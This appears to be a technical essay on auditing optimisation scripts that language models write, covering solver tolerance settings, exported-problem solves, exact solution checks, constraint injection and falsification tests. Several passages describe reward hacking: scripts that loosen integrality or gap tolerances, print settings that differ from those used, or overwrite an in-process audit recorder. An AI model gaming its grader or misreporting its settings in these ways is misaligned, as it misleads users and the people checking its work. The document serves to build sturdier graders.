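PEARL's count of wrong values doesn't distinguish between those caused by a faulty formulation, a loosened gap or a stop at the default gap. It also leaves out every script that loosened a setting and still matched the reference, because PEARL records that as a success. OMSO's "implementation error" is similarly broad.

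These studies therefore don't establish how often language models loosen solver tolerances, or whether training makes them do it more. They do establish that loosening tolerances wouldn't lower the published rewards if the answer still matched. The few printed scripts show no sign of the practice. Chen and colleagues print three for the four-machine problem and one for a company that delivers tyres by plane and lorry, and none of them sets any tolerances. But researchers choose such examples to illustrate a method, so they would be unlikely to pick a script with an odd setting.

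A group that trains these models could measure this directly without much difficulty. Each training run produces thousands of scripts, and a program could count how many set a gap or tolerance at the start and at the end of training. Grouping the counts by how long each problem takes to solve would test the time-limit explanation, since a model that loosens the gap to finish in time should do so mainly on slow problems.

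## Auditing the solver settings a script used

The quickest way to count solver settings across thousands of scripts is to search their text. But a setting can take effect without appearing in the text, so a reliable audit has to record the settings as the solver runs. A grader can also solve the script's problem itself, which makes the script's settings irrelevant.

| Audit | What the grader needs | What it catches | What it misses |
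|---|---|---|---|
| Source scan | The script's text | Settings written out in the code | Settings from files, libraries, environment variables and changed defaults |
| Settings record | Control over the process that calls the solver | The parameter values in force during the solve | Slack built into the model, such as an oversized big-M |
| Grader-run solve | An exported copy of the problem, a solver and time | Wrong answers caused by loosened parameters or misreporting | A wrong model |

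### Scanning the source

In Gurobi's Python interface, `m.Params.MIPGap = 0.05` widens the gap to 5%, and a search for "MIPGap" finds it. These three pieces of code can also set a gap:

```python
env = gp.Env(params={"MIPGap": 0.05})

for name, value in json.load(open("config.json")).items():
    m.setParam(name, value)

prob.solve(pulp.PULP_CBC_CMD(gapRel=0.05))
```

The `Env` line passes the setting while creating an environment, the object that holds a session's parameters. Gurobi documents this method, but a search for `setParam` or `m.Params` would miss it. The loop reads both the setting's name and its value from a file, so neither is in the script. The last line uses PuLP's name for the gap instead of the solver's.

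A scan therefore needs a list of option names for every modelling library as well as every solver. AIMMS's *Write Parameter File* refers to a table that translates AIMMS's option names into Gurobi's. The list also goes out of date when names change. AMPL's interface to Gurobi renamed mip:opttol to lp:opttol in 2025, according to AMPL's *GUROBI Changelog*. The interface also accepts options from an environment variable, which is outside the script.

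Gurobi can also take settings from a file that the script never mentions. Gurobi's *Configuration Files* describes an optional file named gurobi.env, which the solver reads from the current working directory whenever it creates an environment. If the file contains the line "MIPGap 0.05", models built in that environment start with a 5% gap, and Gurobi confirms that this works from every programming interface. If one generated script left such a file behind and the grader ran the next script in the same directory, the next script would inherit a loose gap it never set. Starting each script in an empty directory prevents this, although a script can still write the file itself before it builds its model.

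Defaults can change too. In 2022, AMPL raised the default relative tolerance for replacing a nonlinear function with straight-line segments from 0.00001 to 0.01. An unchanged script that relied on the default could then have an approximation error a thousand times larger. AMPL also notes that Gurobi 14 changes the default for how parameters carry over between the stages of a multi-objective problem, so the same MIPGap line could have a different effect after an upgrade.

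A scan also finds settings that have no effect. A setting may be in a branch of the code that never runs, or a later line may overwrite it. In CPLEX, loading a parameter file can also cancel an earlier setting. According to IBM's *Saving parameter settings to a file in the C API*, the solver first resets every parameter to its default and then applies the file. If a script sets a 5% gap and then loads a file that doesn't set the gap, the solver uses the default gap.

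Despite these faults, a scan is the right tool for a first count because it works on stored scripts and needs no solver licence and very little computing. Parsing the Python code instead of searching the raw text removes matches in comments. Either way, the scan counts the settings visible in the scripts, which may be more or fewer than the settings that took effect.

### Recording the settings in force

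All four solvers can write their changed settings to a file:

| Solver | Function | What to know |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | Model.write, with a file name ending in .prm | Leaves out parameters whose values are text |
| CPLEX | CPXwriteparam | Puts a version number in the first line |
| SCIP | SCIPwriteParams, with onlychanged set to true | Can write every parameter instead |
| HiGHS | Highs_writeOptionsDeviations | Highs_writeOptions writes every option |

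The Gurobi row follows Gurobi's *Other File Formats*. The main record omits text parameters, which occasionally matters. Gurobi's command-line tool can run several searches on the same problem at once, each with its own settings file, and it stops when the first search finishes. Gurobi documents a text parameter, ConcurrentSettings, that lists those files. If one file sets a 5% gap, that search will probably finish first, and the main record won't show why.

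The solver's log also records parameter settings. A Gurobi 13 log posted in *AssertionError in Gurobi.jl with OptimalityTarget = 1 on simple nonlinear model (Gurobi 13)* has a line for the parameter the script set, followed by a block headed "Non-default parameters". The block lists OptimalityTarget and NonConvex, but the script sets only OptimalityTarget. The modelling library or the solver must have set NonConvex, so a grader can't assume that the script set every non-default value.

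CPLEX prints its changed parameters near the top of its log, and HiGHS prints the gap tolerance beside the final gap. But scripts control how much the solver prints. IBM's *MIP node log display information* lists six levels of detail for the CPLEX search log, and at the lowest level the log shows nothing until the solver has found an optimal solution. Gurobi's OutputFlag parameter can turn the log off. Log wording also varies by version, so a program that reads logs may need updating after a solver upgrade.

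A list of changed settings is short and easy to read, but it depends on the solver's defaults, so the grader should also record the solver's version and the actual values of the gap, feasibility and integrality tolerances. The same values can still have different effects in different releases. For example, Gurobi changed its heuristics, the quick methods that look for good solutions, in version 11.0.1 so that they pass the feasibility tolerance on to the smaller problems they solve.

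### Why the grader has to make the record

The short report recommended earlier reads the settings after the solve. This script would defeat it:

```python
m.Params.MIPGap = 0.05
m.optimize()
m.Params.MIPGap = 0.0001
print("Gap setting:", m.Params.MIPGap)
```

The script prints the default gap, but the solver ran with a 5% gap. There may be an innocent reason, such as restoring the default before another solve. A script could also print a hard-coded description of its settings that was true of an earlier draft. Either way, the grader needs the values from when the solve began.

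One way to get them is to replace Gurobi's model class before the script starts:

```python
import gurobipy as gp

class AuditedModel(gp.Model):
    def optimize(self, callback=None):
        self.write("/audit/settings.prm")
        self.write("/audit/problem.mps")
        super().optimize(callback)

gp.Model = AuditedModel
```

Every call to `optimize` on such a model now saves the settings and the problem before solving. A working version would number the files, since a script may solve several problems, and would also handle models that the script reads from a file instead of building.

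This recorder runs in the same Python process as the script, so the script could overwrite the files or restore the original class. That is unlikely with ordinary scripts, but it matters more in training, because a model could find any weakness that raises its score. A safer design runs the solver in a separate process, which receives the problem and the requested settings and saves its own record where the script can't write.

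Recording the tolerances at the start of the solve is enough, because a Gurobi callback can't change the gap tolerance or any other tolerance during the search. It can change only the limits on time, work, nodes and iterations, and one heuristic setting.

### Solving the exported problem under fixed settings

In the strongest audit, the script only builds the problem and exports it to a file, and the grader solves that file under its own settings. The script's tolerances and print statements then have no effect on the score.

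SIRL already reads exported LP files to look for modelling techniques and count integer variables, but Chen and colleagues take the answer from running the model's own code. Solving the exported file would be a small addition, though the choice of file format would matter more.

Gurobi's *Model File Formats* explains that Gurobi writes MPS files, an older and less readable format, in full precision, so a model read back from one is bit-for-bit identical to the original. LP files typically don't preserve the exact coefficients or the order of the variables. This doesn't affect a count of integer variables, but a grader that allows an error of one millionth should use MPS, which Gurobi's *File Formats* also recommends for optimisation. For CPLEX, IBM's *Other file formats* calls SAV the numerically accurate binary format.

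The format alone doesn't guarantee precision, because the library that writes the file may round the numbers. Morgades (2022), in *Saving model in file with high float precision*, reported that MPS files from OR-Tools seemed to keep only five digits. Suppose two depots can each handle 61,728 units and must together handle exactly 123,456. With five significant digits, the capacities are unchanged but the demand becomes 123,460, so the exported problem has no solution, although the original does. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, describe a mode that reads MPS and LP files in exact arithmetic, but it can't recover digits lost when the file was written.

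A grader can check for such changes with Gurobi's model fingerprint, a short code near the top of the log that Gurobi calculates from all the attributes of the model's components. If the fingerprint from the script's run matches the one from the exported file, the two problems are almost certainly the same. The grader should investigate a mismatch, but it may have a harmless cause, such as a starting solution that the MPS file leaves out.

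The grader should run its solver in a fresh directory so it doesn't read a gurobi.env file left by the script. It also needs an optimality gap tolerance tight enough for its scoring threshold. If the solver runs out of time, the grader should record the incumbent and the bound and treat the case as unresolved, since a slow proof doesn't mean the script's model is wrong.

Under these settings, the depot scripts that raised the integrality tolerance to 0.1 would get 1000 instead of 90. The depot script that declared y as continuous would still get 90, because its error is in the model, which the settings don't change. A big-M constant of 1,000,000 would also remain in the file, so the grader would need a tighter integrality tolerance than Gurobi's default to get the right answer.

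An MPS file can contain its own tolerances. If the file has several objectives, each can have tolerances that control how far the solver may worsen it to improve a less important one. Some nonlinear constraints have a line of options that includes the permitted approximation error. Resetting the solver's parameters wouldn't remove either of these, so the grader has to read the file to find them.

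Other problems can't be captured in a single exported file. Scripts for routing problems often start with few constraints and use a callback to add more whenever the solver proposes an invalid route. The exported file lacks those added constraints, so the grader's solve could return an invalid route with a better objective value. Gurobi requires such scripts to turn on the LazyConstraints parameter, so the grader can use the settings record to spot them. Scripts that solve a sequence of problems, each based on the previous answer, also need separate treatment.

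If the grader runs the solve itself and ignores the script's settings, loosening them earns no reward in training, so the model has no reason to hide it. A grader that penalised certain parameter names could instead teach a model to loosen the problem in a way the grader doesn't check. But when the grader ignores the settings, a habit of loosening them may go unnoticed, and a user who later runs the script as written will get the loosened settings. The settings are therefore worth recording even when they don't affect the score.

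### The dispute over a 1% gap

If an audit finds that a script set a gap of 1%, some graders would call this sensible and others a failure to do the task.

One reason to be lenient about a loosened gap is that stopping at a nonzero gap is ordinary practice. A description of Gurobi's stopping rules, reposted in *Gurobi Options*, calls setting MIPGap a "common termination choice". Gurobi's tuning tool, which searches for faster parameters, by default compares settings by the remaining gap when a MIP doesn't finish. Solver developers also use nonzero gaps in their own tests. Hojny and colleagues openly state that they count a nonlinear problem as solved at a relative gap of 0.0001 or an absolute gap of 0.000001.

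Uncertain data is another reason to accept a 1% gap. If the order in the four-machine problem turns out to be 5% larger, the factory has to make another 100 units on machine A, at an extra cost of 2,000 yuan. A 1% gap on the minimum cost of 37,000 yuan is about 370 yuan. It would be odd to spend hours of computing time closing that gap when a forecast error could change the cost by five times as much.

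The case for strictness is that the task asked for the minimum. Small differences can matter despite forecast errors, because people often use a solver to compare two options under the same forecast. Suppose replacing one machine would save the factory 300 yuan. If each solve can return a cost about 370 yuan too high, the comparison can favour the wrong option. The user may also rely on the answer in ways the script's author can't foresee. In a benchmark, allowing a loose gap is unfair to models that spent their time proving the result.

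I find the strict case more convincing when the task requires a proven optimum, and the lenient case more convincing when it sets a deadline or calls for a good plan. Many tasks just call for the lowest cost, and these are harder to judge. They can reasonably be read as allowing the solver's default gap, since a correct script with no settings would use it. But the default differs between solvers, so it is better for the grader to choose a gap and include it in the prompt, in a sentence such as "Prove the cost to within 0.01%, or report the best cost and bound you found."

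The lenient argument doesn't extend to an integrality tolerance of 0.1, which would let the solver accept a depot that is 9% open, when a depot must be either open or closed. Some quantities, such as time, can reasonably be either integer or continuous, so Chen and colleagues ignore errors in variable type on certain test problems. A script can declare such a variable continuous, which is clearer than declaring it integer and loosening the tolerance.

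### A rule for judging a setting

The grader should judge a setting by how it affects the claim in the script's output. Settings that affect only how the solver searches need no explanation. Settings that let the solver stop earlier are acceptable if the task allows a weaker result and the output describes that result accurately. Settings that let invalid plans count as valid are unacceptable unless the task permits the violation.

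For Gurobi, this gives the following table:

| Verdict | Settings |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Threads, Seed, MIPFocus, Heuristics, Cuts and logging settings; any tolerance tighter than the default |
| Allowed if declared | MIPGap or MIPGapAbs above the default, within what the task allows; limits on time, nodes or solutions; target values such as BestObjStop |
| Disallowed | IntFeasTol above the default; FeasibilityTol above the default, unless the task states how much violation is acceptable; a gap wider than the task allows |

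To declare a setting, the script should print the setting's value with the incumbent and the bound. It should call the answer the minimum only if the bound supports that. The grader can then compare the declaration with its own record.

Parameters outside the table need the same test. For example, BarConvTol controls when the barrier method, an alternative to simplex for linear programs, may stop. Its default is 10⁻⁸, but Gurobi allows values up to 1 and still returns OPTIMAL when the method meets the chosen tolerance. A script must therefore declare a loose BarConvTol too, even though the parameter's name contains neither "gap" nor "feasibility".

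The rule doesn't depend on motive, so it also covers honest mistakes. People misunderstand these parameters too. In *Gurobi Parameters*, a forum thread, Monir Sabbaghtorkan had assumed that MIPGapAbs was the absolute value of MIPGap. Someone who believed this and set MIPGapAbs to 0.03 to get a 3% gap would get a tolerance of 0.03 yuan on a cost of 37,000, far stricter than intended. On an objective of 0.5, the same setting would allow a gap of 6%.

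### Three scripts under the rule

The first script tightens its tolerances:

```python
m.Params.IntFeasTol = 1e-9
m.Params.MIPGap = 0
m.optimize()
if m.Status == GRB.OPTIMAL:
    print("Minimum cost, within tolerances:", m.ObjVal)
```

A second script sets a wider gap and declares it:

```python
m.Params.MIPGap = 0.01
m.optimize()
if m.SolCount > 0:
    print("Best cost found:", m.ObjVal, "lower bound:", m.ObjBound)
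    print("Gap setting: 1%")
```

The last script loosens integrality without declaring it:

```python
m.Params.IntFeasTol = 0.1
m.Params.OutputFlag = 0
m.optimize()
print("Optimal cost:", m.ObjVal)
```

The verdicts depend partly on the task:

| Script | Task asks for a proven minimum | Task asks for a plan within 1% of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Tightened tolerances | Accept | Accept |
| Declared 1% gap | Accept if the final gap is small enough, otherwise mark as incomplete | Accept |
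| Integrality tolerance of 0.1 | Reject the setting | Reject the setting |

A scan that flagged every tolerance line would flag all three scripts, including the one that asked for more accuracy than the default.

If the script with the declared gap finishes with the bound equal to the incumbent, it has the same proof as a script with a zero gap, and the grader should accept it. If the final gap is 0.8%, the answer is incomplete for a task that asks for a proven minimum, but the script has still reported its result accurately. A grader that gives it the same mark as a false claim of optimality removes any reward for declaring the gap.

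The script with the loose integrality tolerance could also print the right answer for the depot, 1000, if presolve sets y to 1 first. The grader can give credit for it if its own solve gives the same result. It should still record the setting as disallowed, because the same script could return 90 on a different version of the solver.

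## Checking the returned solution without trusting the solver

Testing the plan the script returned takes much less computation than solving the exported problem again, which can be slow on a large MIP and still relies on a solver. The grader puts the plan's values into the constraints and objective and does the arithmetic, which takes a single pass through the problem and usually no search. This shows whether the plan satisfies the constraints and whether its objective value matches the one the script reported, but not whether a better plan exists.

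### The check step by step

The grader first needs the variable values, such as the quantity through each depot and whether the depot is open. Many benchmarks don't collect these values, so the prompt has to ask for them in a fixed format. The model-written script shouldn't check its own solution. In *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes programs that search for solutions to open mathematical problems. Each program must save its solution to a file, and a separate evaluator that the program can't edit then checks and scores it.

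With the values in hand, the check has six steps:

1. Read the value of every variable, and reject the answer if any are missing.
2. Find the nearest whole number for each variable that should be whole. Reject the answer if the difference exceeds the grader's integrality tolerance. Otherwise, replace the value with the whole number.
3. Put the values into the original constraints and calculate each violation.
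4. If a constraint fails, keep the whole-number variables fixed and solve for the others again. Reject the answer if no values work. Otherwise, repeat step 3 with the new values.
5. Recalculate the objective value.
6. Compare it with the value the script claimed.

For the depot problem, everything except step 4 fits in a few lines of Python:

```python
from fractions import Fraction as F

def check_depot(x, y, claim, int_tol=F("0.00001"), tol=F("0.000001")):
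    x, y, claim = F(x), F(y), F(claim)
    whole = round(y)
    if abs(y - whole) > int_tol:
        return "y is not whole"
    violation = max(9 - x, x - 100 * whole, -whole, whole - 1)
    if violation > tol:
        return "constraint violated"
    cost = 1000 * whole
    return "valid" if abs(cost - claim) <= tol else "wrong cost"
```

With an integrality tolerance of 0.1, a solver can return x = 9 and y = 0.09 at a cost of 90. The call `check_depot("9", "0.09", "90")` returns "y is not whole", because 0.09 differs from zero by 9,000 times the grader's tolerance.

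Even a grader that rounded y to 0 would reject the answer, because x would then have to be at least 9 and at most 0.

Step 4 keeps the grader from rejecting a solution because of a small, harmless rounding error. Suppose a solver returns x = 100.00005 and y = 1.0000005, which Gurobi's default tolerances allow. Once the grader rounds y to 1, x exceeds the depot's capacity by 0.00005 and fails the test. But any x from 9 to 100 works with y = 1, so step 4 finds a valid plan at the same cost.

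Step 4 uses a solver, but only for a linear program, and step 3 then checks its answer. The grader has to trust the solver only when it reports that no values satisfy the constraints.

The check should report on the plan and the cost separately. In the four-machine problem, a run with loosened tolerances can leave machine A's set-up variable at 8/9 and report a cost of 36,889 yuan. The strict test rejects that answer. If the grader rounds the variable up to 1, however, the plan passes every constraint and only the claimed cost is wrong.

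### Exact fractions

The code uses fractions because rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can make a valid solution appear to violate a constraint. If two shipments of 0.1 and 0.2 tonnes fill a container with a limit of 0.3, Python calculates the total as 0.30000000000000004, which is over the limit. With fractions, the violation is exactly zero.

The grader should read the numbers as text, because in Python `Fraction("0.1")` is exactly one tenth, while `Fraction(0.1)` is the nearby binary number stored in its place. The task's data should also come from the original decimals, since a script or export may have rounded them.

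Exact arithmetic is slow for a solver, which performs a huge number of operations, but a single check needs only a few for each constraint. It can also handle some nonlinear constraints. To test whether two circles overlap, the grader would normally calculate the distance between their centres, which involves a square root. If it compares the squares instead, the test becomes

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

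which fractions can evaluate exactly.

### Choosing the grader's tolerances

The grader needs its own tolerances, independent of those the script set. If they are tighter than the solver's defaults, the grader will reject some solutions from scripts that left the defaults alone. For example, Gurobi can return y = 0.999995 at its default settings, and a grader with an integrality tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would reject it. An integrality tolerance of 10⁻⁵ matches the loosest default among the four solvers.

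This tolerance is no tighter than the solver's, but the rounding in step 2 removes the slack before the grader tests any constraints. For the depot with a big-M constant of 1,000,000, default settings allow y = 0.000009, which costs less than a penny. This value passes the integrality test. The grader then rounds it to 0 and catches the error, because the constraint x ≤ 1,000,000y now fails by 9.

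The grader's tolerance for constraint violations should suit the task's units. The grader should calculate violations from each constraint as the task states it, because a script can rescale a 100-pallet limit so that an excess of 10 pallets appears as a violation of 10⁻⁶.

MIPLIB, the standard public library of MIP test problems, distributes a solution checker that calculates a solution's violations exactly, then compares them with set tolerances for constraints and integrality. A benchmark can do the same and record the largest violation beside the verdict, so that anyone can apply a different tolerance later.

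The tolerance in step 6 can be tight because both costs are for the same plan. Unlike objective matching, the check distinguishes a feasible plan that isn't the cheapest from an impossible one. If a search stops at 105 when the optimum is 101, the plan it returns passes because it is feasible and does cost 105. The answer of 28.57 golf carts fails because carts come in whole numbers.

### Circle packing under different tolerances

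The effect of a grader's tolerance is easy to measure in a circle-packing problem that several language-model systems have worked on. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles inside a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In each system, models write and revise programs that search for a packing, and an evaluator scores the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reported a sum of 2.63586276, compared with an earlier record of 2.634.

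Later systems used slightly different rules. According to Wang and colleagues, AlphaEvolve allows no overlap, while OpenEvolve, an open-source version of it, allows 10⁻⁶. They give ShinkaEvolve's tolerance as 10⁻⁷, but the first-hand account in *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) is better evidence for that system's main run, and it reports that the run used OpenEvolve's checking script with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

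A packing with tiny overlaps is easy to repair. Reducing every radius by δ reduces the overlap between two circles by 2δ and moves each circle's edge δ further from the wall. Lange and colleagues found that a reduction of 10⁻⁸ was enough for their packing to pass AlphaEvolve's exact check. With 26 circles, that costs 26 × 10⁻⁸:

2.635983099 − 0.00000026 = 2.635982839

The repair also shows that little of the score came from the tolerance. If shrinking each radius by 10⁻⁸ removes every overlap, the largest overlap was only about 2 × 10⁻⁸, a fiftieth of what the checker allowed. Even if a packing used the full tolerance, repairing it would reduce each radius by at most 10⁻⁶, or 0.000026 in total. ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is about 0.00012, so it doesn't depend on the tolerance.

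Whether ThetaEvolve or ShinkaEvolve holds the record depends on which ShinkaEvolve score is used. ThetaEvolve's reported sum of 2.63598308 is higher than ShinkaEvolve's strict score of 2.635982839 but lower than its score under the looser rule, 2.635983099. Wang and colleagues also search under the looser rule, then shrink the radii to meet the strict one. To rank scores this close, a grader should repair every packing in the same way before comparing them.

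Searching under a looser rule can be useful. When Lange and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve with the exact check throughout, it needed more attempts and reached 2.635977709, slightly less than the repaired packing. The looser rule was harmless because a strict check came afterwards.

Repairing the packing worsens its objective value of about 2.6 by only 0.00000026, but repairing the depot plan means opening the depot, which raises the cost from 90 to 1000.

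### When the check has the wrong constraints

If the grader takes the constraints for its solution check from the generated script, the check will repeat any mistakes in them. For example, if the script wrongly declares the depot's y as continuous, x = 9 and y = 0.09 pass every test.

The grader therefore needs a reference model, which is its own trusted statement of the variables, constraints and objective. For circle packing, this is a few lines of code. For a business problem described in plain English, someone has to write the formulation, and many benchmarks store only the correct objective value.

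A trusted evaluator can also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues found one in the evaluator that AlphaEvolve's developers published for another mathematical problem. The score should have used the largest absolute value in a list of numbers, but the code took the absolute value of the largest number. For a list of 1 and −3, the correct result is 3, but the code gives 1. With the correct formula, AlphaEvolve's solution scores substantially worse than the reported 1.4557 (lower is better).

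Even a perfect reference model tests only the plan that the script returned. A script that omits a constraint can still return a valid plan if the constraint happens not to matter for the current data, but it may fail on other data. To find such errors, the grader has to test the script's model as well as its plan. Two recent methods do this, one by using known plans and the other by changing the data.

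### Testing the model with known plans

*Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called constraint injection. The grader gives the script's model one plan that should work and several that shouldn't, and checks whether the model accepts only the first.

For the depot, x = 9 with y = 1 is a good plan, and x = 9 with y = 0 is a bad one. A model without the constraint x ≤ 100y would allow the bad plan, while adding an invented limit of x ≤ 8 would rule out the good one.

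Luo and colleagues applied the method to vehicle routing, where lorries deliver to customers from a depot at the lowest total cost. A common mistake is to leave out the constraint that every route must pass through the depot. The model then allows a "subtour", in which a lorry circles among customers without visiting the depot. If the cheapest plan the faulty model allows contains no subtours, the model still gives the right cost.

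Their grader starts with an expert-written model for each type of routing problem. It builds a good plan by repeatedly sending a lorry to the nearest customer it can serve, then changes that plan to make bad ones. Each bad plan is meant to break only one type of constraint, because a model could reject a plan that broke two even if the model omitted one of those constraints.

Some constraints need a change to the data as well. In one example, two lorries carry loads of 14.5 and 16.1. Moving a customer from the second lorry to the first changes the loads to 18.0 and 12.6, but this is a violation only if the capacity is below 18.0. The grader therefore sets the capacity 85% of the way from the first lorry's old load to its new one:

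14.5 + 0.85 × (18.0 − 14.5) ≈ 17.48

The original plan still fits, and the changed plan exceeds the limit by about 0.5.

To inject a plan, the grader adds equations to the script's model that fix the trips between customers. For customers u and v and lorries k, the equation is

Σₖ xᵤᵥᵏ = 1 if the plan goes from u to v, and 0 otherwise

For a bad plan, the grader adds further equations that keep each route on a single lorry. Otherwise, the solver could repair an overloaded route by giving part of it to the other lorry. The grader also replaces the objective with a constant, so the solver only checks whether the plan is feasible.

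Luo and colleagues used this test to filter training data for VRPCoder, a small model that writes Gurobi code for routing problems. Two larger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the training scripts. Of 7,347 scripts with the right objective value, 550 (7.5%) failed the injection test. In 450 cases the script's optimisation model accepted a bad plan, and in 100 it rejected the good one. More than half of the 450 involved unserved customers or subtours. The grader also fails scripts that it can't test, such as those with unfamiliar variable names, so some of the 550 may have been correct.

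The test also counted for 30% of the reward when VRPCoder trained by reinforcement learning. Matching the objective counted for 50%, and building a valid Gurobi model for the other 20%. Accuracy on a benchmark of 700 routing problems was higher with injection than without it:

| Training stage | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example scripts | 85.57% | 88.43% |
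| After reinforcement learning | 89.00% | 93.00% |

These gains from injection are encouraging, but the benchmark checks only the objective value, so the results don't show how many scripts with the right answer still had faulty constraints.

The method concentrates on trips between customers, so it doesn't directly test every rule about leaving and returning to the depot. Because each bad plan breaks only one type of constraint, the method can miss errors that appear only when constraints interact. Penalties for late delivery affect cost rather than feasibility, so objective matching has to cover them. Luo and colleagues tested the method only on routing, and other kinds of problem would need their own expert-written models and bad plans.

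Solver settings create two more difficulties. Injection can't reveal a loosened optimality gap, because every feasible plan is equally good when the objective is constant. A loosened integrality tolerance could make a correct model fail. In the lorry example, a tolerance of 0.1 would let the solver assign 0.902 of each route to one lorry and 0.098 to the other. The first lorry's load would then be

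0.902 × 18.0 + 0.098 × 12.6 ≈ 17.47

which is just under the limit of 17.48. The model could accept the overloaded plan, and the grader would conclude that the capacity constraint was missing. Resetting the tolerances before each test prevents this.

### Testing how the model responds to new data

The other method needs no example plans. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, change the numbers in a problem, solve it again and check whether the result changes as it must. For instance, if a customer asks for more goods, the minimum cost can't fall, because raising a requirement can only rule out plans.

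Each number in the task has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and the role determines the test. Here are five of the tests, applied to the depot and the four machines:

| Change | What a correct model must do |
|---|---|
| Raise the depot's demand from 9 to 12 | Give a cost that is no lower |
| Cut the depot's capacity from 100 to 0 | Become infeasible |
| Cut the depot's demand to 0 | Give a cost of exactly 0 |
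| Make machine A extremely expensive | Give the same cost as a model without A |
| Swap all the data for machines A and B | Give the same cost as before |

Some tests apply only under certain conditions. For example, cutting a capacity to zero should make a problem infeasible only if no other source can meet the demand, so the grader first confirms this on a trusted formulation. If the roles and conditions are right, a failed test proves that the model is wrong. Li and Hai describe the method as falsification because passing a test does not prove the model correct.

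They compared it with ReLoop, an earlier method that cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and flags a possible missing constraint if the objective changes by less than 5%. This fails whenever a correct plan has spare capacity. The best plan for the four machines doesn't use machine B, so cutting B's capacity from 1,000 units to 1 leaves the cost at 37,000 yuan, and ReLoop would flag a correct model.

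Li and Hai ran both methods on 326 correct models from NL4OPT, then on thousands of copies with one inserted change each. This table gives the share of models that each method flagged:

| Model | Li and Hai, with a trusted formulation | Li and Hai, without one | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Minimise and maximise swapped | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| Constraint direction reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
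| Cost or profit term missing | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |

With a trusted formulation, the tests caught 56.1% of errors across these five types. The threshold test caught more errors of some types, but it also flagged over half of the correct models, so its flags are much weaker evidence of an error. A grader like this would penalise many correct scripts in training.

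The tests also caught errors that objective matching cannot detect. Across a wider group of eight error types, 1,321 faulty models still gave the right objective value, and the tests flagged 40.4% of these. The tests take little computation, about 25 solves and 0.014 seconds per model on these small problems.

The method is weakest at detecting missing constraints. If the grader has a trusted formulation, it can check whether a capacity of zero makes the problem infeasible, as it should. Without that formulation, it can test only the constraints that the model contains, so the detection rate for deleted constraints falls to zero.

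The tests can miss other errors even when the formulation is trusted. They can't detect an extra constraint that never affects the result under any of their changes. The tests in the table would also miss the error in the depot script that declares y as continuous. The cost it returns is 10 times the demand, so it still rises when demand rises and is zero when demand is zero, and the problem still becomes infeasible when capacity is zero.

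The tests avoid false alarms only if the grader has the right role for each number. When Li and Hai had a language model extract the roles from the task text, the tests flagged 155 of 562 NL4OPT answers that had the right objective value. A review of all 155 found that 119 of the optimisation models were correct and the extracted roles were wrong. Skipping tests whose assumed role conflicted with the optimisation model's own use of a number cut these flags from 155 to 13, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

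A capable language model can catch more errors than the tests, but with some false alarms. On a smaller set of 132 altered optimisation models and 60 correct ones, the tests caught 47.7% of the alterations with no false alarms. A majority vote over five verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 93.2% but wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct models. Most of the false alarms from DeepSeek-V4-flash and its variants were about a missing whole-number requirement that the reference formulation didn't have either. Li and Hai suggest acting on the proven failures first and treating the language model's verdicts as advice.

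The script's settings don't affect these tests, because the language model writes its formulation in a structured format and the grader solves it with HiGHS. The grader sets the feasibility and integrality tolerances to 10⁻⁹ but counts a result as a failure only if its relative error exceeds 10⁻⁵. That margin prevents false alarms from the solver's rounding errors.

Li and Hai also audited a larger version of the depot problem. A bakery chain has three depots, Aston, Brook and Carle, and must supply 370 crates a week to four stores. The cheapest plan opens Brook and Carle and costs $2,760. When they swapped Brook's capacity with one store's demand, the tests flagged the model and identified the two numbers. But when they deleted the constraint that Brook can ship only if it is open, every test passed, even though the cost fell to $2,150.

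The $610 difference is the cost of operating Brook. A solution check with the right constraints would catch this error, because the returned plan ships 180 crates from a closed depot.

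## Checking the claim that the solution is optimal

A grader can check that a plan is valid by putting its values into the constraints. To confirm that the plan is optimal, the grader must also show that no other valid plan is better, which requires a proven bound on the objective value. A valid plan whose objective value equals that bound is optimal.

If a script reports a cost below the true minimum, either its plan breaks a constraint or the reported cost is wrong for that plan, so a solution check catches the error. A valid plan can have a cost above the minimum, so the solution check passes it. A claim that the problem is infeasible also needs a proof, because there is no plan to test.

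The proof that a linear program's solution is optimal is short, needing only one multiplier for each constraint. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2017), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, point out that a MIP may have no small proof. The usual proof has to cover every part of the branch-and-bound search, which is why Borst, Eifler and Gleixner (2024), in *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis*, call optimality harder to verify than feasibility.

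### Proving the minimum by hand

The depot problem is small enough to prove in five lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ≥ 9 | Given |
| 2 | 100y − x ≥ 0 | Given |
| 3 | y ≥ 0.09 | Add lines 1 and 2, then divide by 100 |
| 4 | y ≥ 1 | Round up line 3, because y is whole |
| 5 | 1000y ≥ 1000 | Multiply line 4 by 1000 |

Line 3 multiplies constraints by positive numbers and adds them (a linear combination), so every valid plan must satisfy the result. Since opening the depot costs 1000, line 3 implies that the cost is at least 90, which is the relaxation's bound. Line 4 rounds up, because a whole number that is at least 0.09 must be at least 1.

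Line 5 rules out a claimed cost of 90, whatever status the solver returned, and the grader can check this without the script's values for x and y. The plan x = 9 and y = 1 costs exactly 1000, so 1000 is the minimum.

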